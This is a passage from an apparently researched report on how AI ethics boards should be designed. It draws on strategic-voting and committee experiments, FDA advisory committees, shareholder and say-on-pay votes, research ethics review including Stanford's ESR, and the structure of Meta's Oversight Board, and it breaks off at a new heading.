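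The figures change again if the members don't judge independently. Suppose all five rely on one management briefing, which points to danger 70% of the time when a model is dangerous and 30% of the time when it is safe. They all vote the same way, so the extra votes add no information, and the board stops 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones under every voting rule. A single-member veto, which caught almost every dangerous model when members were independent, now misses 30% of them. These figures also assume that the briefing is honest, but management controls the information and may prefer to slant it.

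Giving some members their own evidence may not help unless the voting rule lets their votes change the outcome. Suppose two of the five members commission separate tests, while the other three follow the briefing. If three votes decide, the three who follow the briefing always determine the result, and the board still stops 70% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones. If two votes can block a model, the two independent members can stop it together, and the figures rise to 85% and 36%.

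A board can also reduce the independent evidence that the rest of a company produces. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work, especially if the board can do only a quick check.

### When members vote strategically

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict can protect innocent defendants much less than it seems to. A single doubtful juror can prevent a conviction, but jurors who, like Levit and Malenko's shareholders, consider only the case in which their own vote would decide the verdict may vote to convict despite private doubts.

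Applying the result to an AI model requires treating "convict" as whichever action needs everyone's agreement. The two possible cases have opposite effects on safety.

Requiring all five board members to approve a release gives each member a veto, but the board can still release dangerous models that it would have stopped if each member had voted on their own evidence. A member who has seen signs of danger knows that their vote matters only if the other four approve. Those four approvals would suggest four clean results, which outweigh one worrying result, so the member may approve as well.

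If all five members must vote to block a model, the company may get less protection from needless delays than the rule appears to offer. A member who thinks the model is safe knows that their vote matters only if the other four want to block it, so they may defer to them and vote to block it too. The board then blocks more models than it would if each member voted according to their own view.

For the five-member board, suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous and that releasing it is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. A member with no evidence would then be indifferent between approving and blocking. Under a single-member veto, if every member voted on their own evidence, a member with worrying evidence would do better to trust the other four's approvals and approve too. But if everyone always approved, those approvals would carry no information, and the same member should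 block. In equilibrium, a member who has seen signs of danger still approves 58% of the time.

| Votes needed to block | Honest voting: dangerous / safe models stopped | Strategic voting: dangerous / safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% / 83% | 82% / 49% |
| 3 | 84% / 16% | 84% / 16% |
| 5 | 17% / 0.2% | 51% / 18% |

When members vote strategically, a simple majority has lower rates of both kinds of error than either extreme. Strategic voting doesn't change the majority rule's error rates, because a member's vote matters only when the other four split evenly, and in that case the member should follow their own evidence.

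A larger board doesn't solve the problem. With individual vetoes, ten strategic members would let through 20% of dangerous models, compared with 18% for five, because each member relies even more on the others, whereas ten honest members would let through almost none. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in a model of juries, where the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury.

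#### Juries in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with groups of three and six people, who decided by either majority or unanimity. Some groups could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted.

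The group decisions matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model less well. The model predicted more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but unanimity produced fewer. People seem to vote strategically, but the unanimity rule still gave some protection against wrongful convictions.

One possible reason is that a few stubborn people can matter a lot under unanimity. In the five-member example, if one member always votes honestly while the other four still vote strategically, the share of dangerous models that get past the single-member veto falls from 18% to about 8%. A company that wants a veto to work might therefore look for members who will object even when alone.

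### What happens when members talk first

The strategic problem arises because members vote without knowing what the others have seen, but board members usually meet and talk. If all five shared their evidence honestly, wanted the same thing and weighed errors as above, they would all want to block a model when at least three of them had seen signs of danger. The board would then stop 84% of dangerous models and 16% of safe ones, whether it needed one vote, three or five.

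Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues against Feddersen and Pesendorfer using a model in which jurors take a non-binding trial vote before the real one. Jurors can reveal their information honestly in the trial vote and then have no reason to vote strategically. *Deliberative Voting* also includes discussion before the vote, which most earlier models had left out.

Sharing information is harder when members disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an executive on the board thinks that releasing a dangerous model is twice as bad as blocking a safe one, while a safety researcher thinks it is thirty times as bad. If all five members reported what they had seen, the executive would want to block the model only after four worrying reports, but the researcher would want to block it after two. The researcher therefore has a reason to report danger that their evidence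 doesn't support, and the executive has a reason to understate danger they have seen evidence of.

In practice, people seem to share more information than this reasoning suggests. Goeree and Yariv (2011, *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*) ran experiments in which groups decided by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members had common interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others. Without discussion, results differed significantly between voting rules, in the directions theory predicted. When members could talk freely before voting, the differences shrank significantly and decisions improved under every rule.

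An ethics board that discusses each case properly may therefore gain little from small changes to the size of the majority it requires. The default outcome would still matter if members failed to reach a decision. A board that votes by email the night before a launch is more like the groups that couldn't talk, so its voting rule may matter more.

When experimenters made subjects pay to communicate, the differences between voting rules returned, and subjects kept talking a lot only under a unanimity rule that required consensus. Feddersen was less optimistic about unanimity. He told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that it "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". The disagreement may depend on what happens when members don't agree. An objector has to persuade the others if members must keep meeting until they all agree, but can simply vote no if one objection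 ends the matter.

In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled a committee that can keep gathering evidence. At each stage, members vote to choose one of two options or to continue, and they stop only when a large enough majority favours one option. Requiring a larger majority led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Under simple majority rule, impatient members could more easily end the search too early.

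For a model release, this would mean requiring, say, four of five votes either to release or to reject, with more testing until one side has four. The extra accuracy comes from the extra evidence, so the rule would do little good if the company stopped testing while the board was divided. Another drawback, which the accuracy figures leave out, is that a competitor may launch during the delay. Impatience is a realistic problem for an ethics board, particularly if some members have a financial interest in the launch.

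### Protecting a reputation

Members may also care about looking competent. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, showed that this concern can affect both what a committee decides and what it tells the public. In their model, a committee either keeps the status quo or adopts a project that looks like a bad idea without further evidence. The members agree about the project's value but hold different private information, and outsiders never learn whether the decision was right.

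Competent members in this model all see the truth, so if two members disagree, at least one of them must be incompetent. Both members, including the one who lost the argument, therefore have a reason to hide the disagreement after the decision. Visser and Swank, in the 2005 working-paper version, quote a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve saying that its governors should argue in meetings "but close ranks in public". They also cite a finding that only 8% of votes on policy directives in the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

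Members' concern for their reputations can also distort the decision. If the committee adopts the unlikely project only when both members have favourable evidence, adoption shows that they agreed, whereas rejection could follow from agreement or disagreement. Adoption therefore makes them look more competent. If each member has a two-thirds chance of being competent, outsiders who understand the rule would raise that estimate to 77% after adoption and lower it to 61% after rejection. To protect their reputations, members with conflicting evidence may then adopt a project that they should reject.

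The desire to look perceptive pushes board members towards the bolder decision, which depends on the board's starting assumption. If everyone expects a model to be safe enough, blocking it is bolder, so members might block too often. If the company has to show that a model is safe, approving it is bolder, so the same motive pushes members towards release. The distortion disappears when an odd-numbered committee should follow the majority of its members' evidence, because both decisions then reveal the same amount of agreement.

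The voting rule matters when some members care more about reputation than others. If members can't misrepresent their evidence, Visser and Swank recommend requiring unanimity for the bold decision, because this lets the member who cares least about reputation block a bad one. But if members can misrepresent their evidence, unanimity may lead them to exaggerate. In one example, two members of a five-person committee care little about reputation and three care a lot. Under unanimity, the three always exaggerate, so the others ignore them and the decision uses only two people's information. If three votes are enough, those three share their evidence honestly with one another, but the decision is biased towards what looks good.

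Replacing a member who worries about reputation with one whose aims are closer to the public's can therefore make decisions worse, if the newcomer and the other members don't trust each other enough to share information.

#### Testing the theory with coloured balls

Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the theory on 282 people in Rotterdam, mostly students and about 21 years old on average. Half formed two-person committees, and the other half judged how competent the committee members were.

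In each round, a computer secretly drew a blue or yellow ball, and each of the two committee members received a coloured ball as a clue. Each clue had a two-thirds chance of coming from a good source, and those clues always matched the secret colour. Otherwise the clue was no better than a coin toss. The members could chat privately before voting. If both voted yellow, the committee gained 110 points when the secret ball was yellow and lost 120 when it was blue. Any other combination of votes earned nothing. Without further evidence, choosing yellow lost 5 points on average, so it was the bold choice.

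In some sessions, members also earned points when the judges thought they had received good information. In some, members could tell the judges how confident they were in the decision.

Much as the theory predicted, the judges rated members higher after the bold choice, yellow. In sessions with no statements and no reward for a good rating, choosing yellow raised a member's rating by about 15 points out of 100, close to the predicted 16. Contrary to the theory, committees that earned points for good ratings chose yellow no more often than the others when their clues conflicted. Members misreported their clues to each other in less than 1% of cases.

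The rewards did affect what members told outsiders. When their ratings affected their earnings, members described themselves as "very confident" 71% of the time and expressed doubt in 3% of statements. When ratings didn't affect earnings, the figures were 28% and 8%. This supports the prediction that experts who care about their reputations will look more united and certain than they are. It gives less support to the claim that concern for reputation distorts their decisions.

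### Publishing votes and dissents

If an ethics board publishes its vote counts, members who disagree in private may agree to vote the same way. A long record of unanimous decisions would then be weak evidence that the members had no doubts. Leaving out names wouldn't remove their motive for doing so, because a split vote still suggests that someone on the board was wrong.

Publishing the discussion itself carries a larger risk. Renes and Visser describe a 2018 experiment by Fehrler and Hughes in which transparency made committee decisions worse, because members shared less information and were less willing to change their minds. In another experiment, Mattozzi and Nakaguma found that whether secrecy or transparency works better depends on how members' abilities and biases combine.

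Keeping everything secret has a drawback too, because it hides evidence of members' competence. In the Rotterdam experiment, the judges learned considerably more about that competence when they saw members' statements as well as their decisions, even though members had reasons to overstate their confidence. The judges correctly gave less weight to confident statements when members stood to gain from them. An ethics board could keep its discussions private but publish its decision with reasons and let any member add a written dissent.

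Some members will want to use that right. Visser and Swank acknowledge that an academic adviser may want a reputation for independence, and a group's representative may need to show that they voted as the group wanted. Many outside ethics boards include such people. Disagreement on these boards can become public, as it did when Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. An occasional split may even make an advisory board's unanimous objections more persuasive.

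Members may also care about their reputation with one another, which *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) treats separately from their reputation with the public. A member who hasn't read the test results can hide this from the public more easily than from four colleagues who have. Regular meetings might therefore encourage members to prepare, even if the board publishes nothing about them.

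### From the laboratory to a company

In the experiments, the experimenters know the correct answer, so they can count every error. They can also change the voting rule while keeping everything else the same. At a company, nobody may ever learn whether a model that the board blocked would have caused harm. Laboratory results are therefore good evidence that a voting rule can change how people use their information, and that discussion can weaken that effect.

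These experiments can't show how large the effect would be on a corporate ethics board. The subjects in Rotterdam knew the exact odds, learned the right answer after each round, and earned about €21 for around two hours. An ethics board has to judge dangers whose probability nobody knows, and its members may work together for years. The subjects also had no employer who could replace them or choose which clues they saw, and when they decided wrongly they lost a few points and harmed nobody outside the room. They were remarkably honest, but board members might be less so in a dispute over a product worth billions of dollars.

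One experiment comes closer to comparing binding and advisory authority. Fehrler and Janas (2021), whose results Renes and Visser summarise, compared delegating a decision to a group of experts with consulting the experts one at a time. Experts gathered more information when consulted individually but combined their information better when they decided as a group. If this holds for AI companies, a binding board might make better use of what its members know but give each of them less reason to gather information.

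However, that comparison changes two things at once, because the experts who could decide met as a group, while those who could only advise did not. Whether or not its board's decisions are binding, a company could combine the two arrangements by having each member submit a written assessment before the board meets to discuss and vote. Members would then have a reason to prepare and would commit to a view before hearing their colleagues' opinions.

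## What advisory and binding bodies have done in medicine, research ethics and shareholder voting

AI ethics boards have made few decisions that anyone can count. Committees that advise on new drugs or review research on people have made far more, and so have shareholders voting on company policy. Some of these bodies can block what they oppose, while others can only advise. Their records show how often decision-makers follow advice when money or health is at stake, although none has quite the same job as an AI ethics board.

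### Advice on new drugs

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before deciding, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of mainly outside medical and scientific experts. The committee meets in public and usually votes on a question from the agency, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA can reject the committee's advice.

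*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later decisions. RAPS reported in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that the FDA went against its advisers in 22% of the 376 meetings studied, and that in three-quarters of those disagreements it was stricter than the committee.

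Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the committee's vote in 88% of the 298 cases where they could compare the two. For new drugs, they made the comparison a year after each vote and again in November 2022.

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
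|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA looked stricter than its advisers one year after their votes. Several years later it looked more lenient, because it had kept approving drugs from both the positive-vote and negative-vote groups. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

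A negative vote therefore often came before a long delay rather than a permanent refusal. Companies could use the delay to collect more evidence, so a late approval didn't necessarily overrule the committee. But the FDA usually approved these drugs without asking the committee to review the new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs and approved all of them. Six of the eight had lost the first vote and won the second.

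In a few cases the FDA clearly didn't wait when its advisers voted to delay approval until clinical trial results arrived. It approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before it had those results.

These figures probably overstate how often an AI company would follow its ethics board. The FDA is a public regulator with its own scientists and earns nothing from a drug's sales, whereas an AI ethics board usually advises the company that will profit from the release. An AI model may also be obsolete after 700 days, so a delay that a drug company could survive might cost an AI company the product's entire value.

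#### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overriding its advisers is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*, 10 of the 11 committee members voted against approval. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and several members resigned in protest. One of them, Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, told The New York Times that this might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory.

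The resignations didn't reverse the approval, but the drug sold very little. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would abandon the drug and put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments.

The committee's public objections may have made it easier for insurers and doctors to refuse the drug. But insurers and doctors could also read the trial results themselves, and Medicare carried out its own review, so it is hard to know how much the committee's vote contributed. An AI company that overrides its ethics board would rarely face a similar obstacle, because people can use a chatbot without an insurer agreeing to pay for it.

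#### Who decides to ask

The FDA usually chooses whether to consult an advisory committee. The division reviewing the drug normally makes that decision, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. In 2021 the agency authorised a third dose of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for the general population without going back to its vaccine committee, which had declined to endorse that step a few months earlier.

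The FDA has also consulted committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% between 2011 and 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said that the agency had cancelled nearly all committee meetings under the current administration.

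Some committees met again in 2026. In July, one FDA panel concluded that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its treatment for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

An agency can therefore follow most of the advice it receives while asking for much less of it. The 88% agreement rate covers only the cases that reached a vote. An AI company that chooses which releases its ethics board reviews could achieve an equally high agreement rate in the same way.

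### Agreement and influence

Even if a board sees every case and decision-makers usually follow its advice, it may have little influence, because it may recommend what they already wanted. This is a selection problem, since the recommendations counted are not a random sample of possible disputes.

Suppose three AI companies each ask an advisory board about 100 planned decisions.

| | Board agrees with management's plan | Board disagrees, management gives way | Board disagrees, management refuses | Advice followed | Decisions changed |
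|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 88 | 0 | 12 | 88% | 0 |
| Company B | 40 | 48 | 12 | 88% | 48 |
| Company C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 20 |

Companies A and B have the same compliance rate, but A's board changed nothing and B's changed almost half the decisions. Company C looks worse than A, although C's board had more influence.

A company's choice of which cases to send to its board can distort the compliance rate further. Suppose Company C stops consulting its board on 30 of the 60 decisions that would cause a dispute, and still gives way in a third of the disputes that remain. It now follows 50 of 70 recommendations, so its compliance rate rises from 60% to 71%, even though the number of decisions the board changes falls from 20 to 10.

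To measure influence, researchers need to know what the decision-maker would have done without the advice. A company could show this by recording its provisional decision before it hears from the board. Without such a record, compliance figures, including those Meta publishes for its Oversight Board, are hard to interpret.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for why the FDA agrees with its advisers so often. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may correctly predict its decision, or the agency may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, suggests that the FDA uses committees strategically, to gain public legitimacy, but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal.

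The FDA can add temporary members to an advisory committee for a particular meeting, which could let it pick people who will agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* examined 88 meetings, at which about half of the members were temporary. If the FDA were picking temporary members for their opinions, their votes should have matched its decisions more often than permanent members' votes did. The temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's decision in 87.5% of meetings, and the permanent members' in 80.7%. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

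Researchers can learn more about whether advice makes a difference from cases in which the FDA's earlier view is on record. In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee backed Replimune's melanoma drug, which the agency had rejected twice, although FDA scientists still had concerns (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). If the agency approves a drug after such a vote, the advice is more likely to have affected the decision, unless the company has also supplied better data.

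A vote a week earlier shows the opposite problem. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that a committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. The result suited the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA. If the FDA followed the recommendation, a compliance count would include it as another success for independent advice, even though the political leadership already wanted that outcome.

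### Shareholder proposals

Shareholder proposals are a harder test of advisory power, because management usually opposes them. Shareholders in a US company can put a proposal, such as removing a takeover defence, to a vote at its annual meeting. Most of these votes are non-binding. Directors who already wanted the change could have made it without a vote.

*Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) examines 620 non-binding shareholder proposals that won a majority between 1997 and 2004. The working-paper version reports that the rate at which boards carried out these proposals almost doubled after 2002, to more than 40%. This is less than half the rate at which the FDA agrees with its committees, but the proposals may have had more influence, since few of the directors would have acted unprompted.

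Directors responded mainly to pressure. They were more likely to act on a proposal when it won more votes or came from a more influential shareholder, and the type of proposal also mattered. Standard measures of how well a company was governed didn't seem to affect the decision. This suggests that non-binding votes can work by making it harder for directors to refuse, even when the votes convey little information, as in Levit and Malenko's model.

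Shareholders can also vote directors out. Companies that adopted a stricter standard for electing directors became more likely than similar companies to carry out shareholder proposals that had won a majority. This fits the idea that directors listen to people who can remove them, although companies that adopted the standard may already have been more willing to listen.

Most ethics boards have no such threat, so they might do worse than shareholders. The study's timing also complicates the comparison, because the increase after 2002 followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when directors were under unusual public scrutiny. Boards took the votes more seriously without needing a change in the votes' formal status, so an AI company's response to advice might also depend on how closely the public is watching.

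### Binding and advisory votes on pay

Shareholder votes on executive pay allow a more direct comparison, because some countries made them binding and others made them advisory. Between 2003 and 2012, eleven developed countries passed "say on pay" laws, which require companies to hold these votes regularly.

Correa and Lel (2016), in *Say on pay laws, executive compensation, pay slice, and firm valuation*, used data from 38 countries to compare companies before and after say on pay laws, with companies not subject to the laws as a control group. Earlier single-country studies had found little evidence that shareholder votes on executive pay reduced it, but often lacked a suitable control group.

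In their summary of the article, Correa and Lel report that the laws lowered chief executives' pay by about 7% relative to the control group and made it about 5% more sensitive to company performance. The votes seem to have had the most effect where shareholders had most reason to complain, since pay fell by 18.5% at companies that had been paying their chief executives excessively.

The earlier working paper, *Say on Pay Laws, Executive Compensation, CEO Pay Slice, and Firm Value*, found that advisory laws affected several aspects of pay policy, while binding laws, which its abstract calls "mandatory", affected only the growth of chief executives' pay. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a simple argument for binding power.

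The finding deserves some caution. The published article's summary reports only the combined effect of the two kinds of law. Only 11 countries were divided between the two kinds, so a few countries could determine the result. Governments also chose which kind to pass, and those that chose a binding vote may have governed countries with different pay levels, typical shareholders or existing shareholder powers.

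There is also a plausible reason why a binding vote might have less effect than an advisory one. *How Much Impact Does Say-on-Pay Have on Executive Compensation?* (2024) points out that if a binding vote fails, the company may have to keep a pay policy that no longer suits it. Shareholders who dislike a new policy might then approve it because the old one is worse. In an advisory vote they can object without that risk, and the directors can respond with a revised plan.

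The same could happen on an AI ethics board whose only power is to cancel a release. Members might hesitate to cancel one over a moderate concern, but they would readily advise a change. An objection would have less drastic consequences if the rules sent a refused model back for specified tests.

Binding votes also differ from one another. Wagner and Wenk (2024) note that most studies concern advisory votes and that researchers know relatively little about binding ones. They compare two designs for binding votes on the amount executives receive, which differ from votes on a general policy. A finding about "binding votes" may therefore depend on what the vote binds the company to do.

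### Research ethics committees

Research ethics committees can block a study before it starts. In the United States they are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. A 1974 federal law required them for much publicly funded research on people, after abuses such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out the ethical principles behind the later federal rules.

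An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, refuse it or require changes, according to Stanford University's *Q&A* on research review. Researchers can't begin collecting data until the IRB approves their plan. In *ESR*, which compares IRBs with a newer review process at Stanford, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write that IRBs rarely reject a study outright and more often approve it or return it with comments.

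A low rejection rate doesn't show whether a committee is strict. The committee may approve almost anything, or researchers may drop their riskiest plans because they expect a refusal. Marino's model of vetoes has a similar implication for investment proposals. The committee may also influence studies mainly through its comments, if researchers change dangerous procedures to get approval. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing the researchers' first plans with the studies they carried out.

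Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, write that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants. They also describe the system as overburdened and its members as inadequately trained. Several of these researchers help run the Stanford alternative, so they have some interest in making this case.

Better evidence would be hard to produce. So much research on people requires review that few comparable studies go without it, and serious injuries are uncommon enough that a small sample would miss them. Comparing research from before and after IRBs existed wouldn't settle the matter either, because medicine and public attitudes changed over the same period.

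Review also takes time. Many IRBs have regular deadlines, such as one a month, so a study that misses one may have to wait for the next. Researchers must seek approval again if they change the design, and an approval may expire after a fixed period, such as three years. These rules suit a clinical trial with a stable plan, but they would be much more disruptive for a company that updates an AI model every few weeks, unless it could agree in advance which small changes didn't need review.

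Some critics think that reviewing a study only before it starts encourages a narrow idea of ethics. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that this review has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They propose adding another review after the research. An AI company's ethics board could similarly examine what happened after a release it had approved, which might improve its later decisions.

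#### Power over a narrow question

An IRB's authority covers only the people who take part in a study. Under US rules, IRBs should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein and colleagues explain that most AI research falls outside IRB review because the subject is an algorithm rather than a person. An IRB could stop a risky classroom trial of an AI tutor, for example, but it couldn't object that the finished product might put teachers out of work.

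A company could create the same gap by giving its ethics board a binding veto over how staff test a model but no authority over how customers use it, where most of the harm would occur.

*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union reviewed the ethics of proposals to its Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. If a proposal was in line for funding, at least two outside experts then screened it, unless staff had already decided that it didn't need full screening. Projects with serious or complex issues went on to a more detailed assessment.

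This escalation path saves the experts' time for harder cases, but it depends on the first stages catching the problem. According to Waeiss and colleagues, the European Research Council, one of the funders in that programme, also writes some researchers' promises into their grant contracts when a project raises complex issues. The funder can then enforce those promises, which were made during ethics review.

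### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers the wider social risks that IRBs leave out. It began in 2020 with a grant programme run by the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Researchers who want a grant must describe the risks their project poses to society and say what they will do about them. They receive the money only after completing the review.

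The institute first selects the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one, rate their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It recommends some for funding immediately and asks the researchers on the others to respond to its comments, sometimes more than once.

The ESR is binding on researchers but only advisory for the institute, which kept the final decision about funding and could in principle fund a project that the panel opposed. This didn't happen in the first year, because the panel eventually supported all 41 proposals it reviewed.

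Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 smaller ones (29%). Three of the smaller ones went through more than one round. The panel raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, including many that it passed without asking for a reply. Counting only the proposals sent back would therefore leave out much of what the panel did.

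The changes the panel obtained varied in strength. One team planned AI tutoring systems for schools, and the panel asked whether the systems would replace teachers or favour students who were already likely to stay in education. The team agreed to design the systems for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with diverse groups of students.

Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel asked for specific safeguards. The researchers first replied with plans to protect their data, which didn't address what might happen once companies sold the technology. They then promised that all their papers would explain why the technology's privacy features mattered, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from misusing the technology.

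#### What researchers thought of it

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page.

The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made. One of them was considering making privacy the main research question after a strong reaction from the panel. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five thought it had changed nothing, and one said the panel's concerns came too late because the team had already collected its data.

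Being sent back doesn't seem to have made researchers hostile to the process. Everyone in that group who answered the survey said they would use it voluntarily, while 37% of those who passed without having to reply said they would use it only if required. The feedback may have been most useful to the researchers who received the most criticism. Researchers often complained that the process gave too little guidance. One medical researcher wanted help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks, a question an AI ethics board must also answer before a release.

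The evaluation of the ESR had no comparison group, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes before the review. Some had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to it. The ESR's designers also ran the evaluation, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. The results are reasonable evidence that compulsory review can change some projects without alienating researchers, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents harm.

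The grants also let the panel review projects before most of the work had begun, when they were easier to change. A corporate board may lack this advantage. AI conferences review ethics much later, when researchers submit a finished paper. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021. A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but the researchers have already done the work. An ethics board consulted just before a launch is in a similar position, because the company has already spent the money and promised the product.

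#### Later years

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the US National Science Foundation. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61%. These figures count the problems that reviewers and researchers identified, but don't measure how many projects changed as a result.

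According to the submission, when the panel finds a project's safeguards inadequate for its risks, it discusses its reasons with the researchers and then informs the funder. The review remains compulsory in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, where the panel's recommendation is one of seven criteria for choosing proposals. The panel's role towards the funder is fairly clearly advisory, since a project's strength on the other criteria could in principle outweigh a poor ethics recommendation.

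In one later case, researchers wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While preparing the ethics statement required for funding, they realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, they concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily went back to the panel for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

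## Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings and advisory recommendations compared

Meta's Oversight Board issues both binding rulings and advisory recommendations to the same company. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of binding power than when comparing drug regulators, shareholders and research ethics committees, which differ in many other ways. The Board rules on whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta has promised to follow those rulings. It also recommends changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta may reject these recommendations.

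### A trust, a company and a board

Meta pays for the board but doesn't employ its members. A trust set up in Delaware in 2019 owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which signs contracts with the members, pays them and hires their staff. Under the board's June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta selects the trustees. The individual trustees manage the company together with the board's co-chairs.

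Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years. They elect new members by majority vote, subject to the trustees' approval. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, and the bylaws forbid removal over a content decision. Meta therefore has no direct way to remove a member whose rulings it dislikes.

Meta's main leverage over the board is its funding. It can't take back money it has already given the trust, but it decides how much more to give. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce news site summarising a Reuters report, lists commitments by Meta of $130 million in 2020 and $150 million in 2022, and a 2024 pledge of at least $30 million a year for three years.

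### From an appeal to a ruling

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process have 15 days to take their case to the board. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members chooses by majority vote which cases to hear, and a majority of the full board can overrule its choice.

Five members then hear the case. The staff assign them at random where possible, but at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* pointed out that people may disagree about which region that is, for example when someone in the United States posts about a politician in Central Asia.

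All five panel members must take part and vote. If one can't attend, the panel has to reschedule or find a replacement, so nobody can change the result by staying away. The board's general rule is to decide by a majority of those present, which on a panel means three votes. Members deliberate in private, and the board publishes the decision with its reasons and any dissents, but doesn't name the panel members.

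The rest of the board reviews the draft before publication. In the original design, described in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), a draft became final once a majority of the whole board approved it. The 2025 bylaws mention a majority vote only for sending a case to a new panel, so a draft that would have failed under the original rule because many members were undecided would now stand. This may be only a change in wording, because the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024) still lists full-board approval as a step.

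The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing the selection. Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling. An ordinary case can therefore take about six months, during which Meta's own decision stands. In urgent cases a panel can rule within 30 days, without a vote of the full board.

### What Meta has promised to obey

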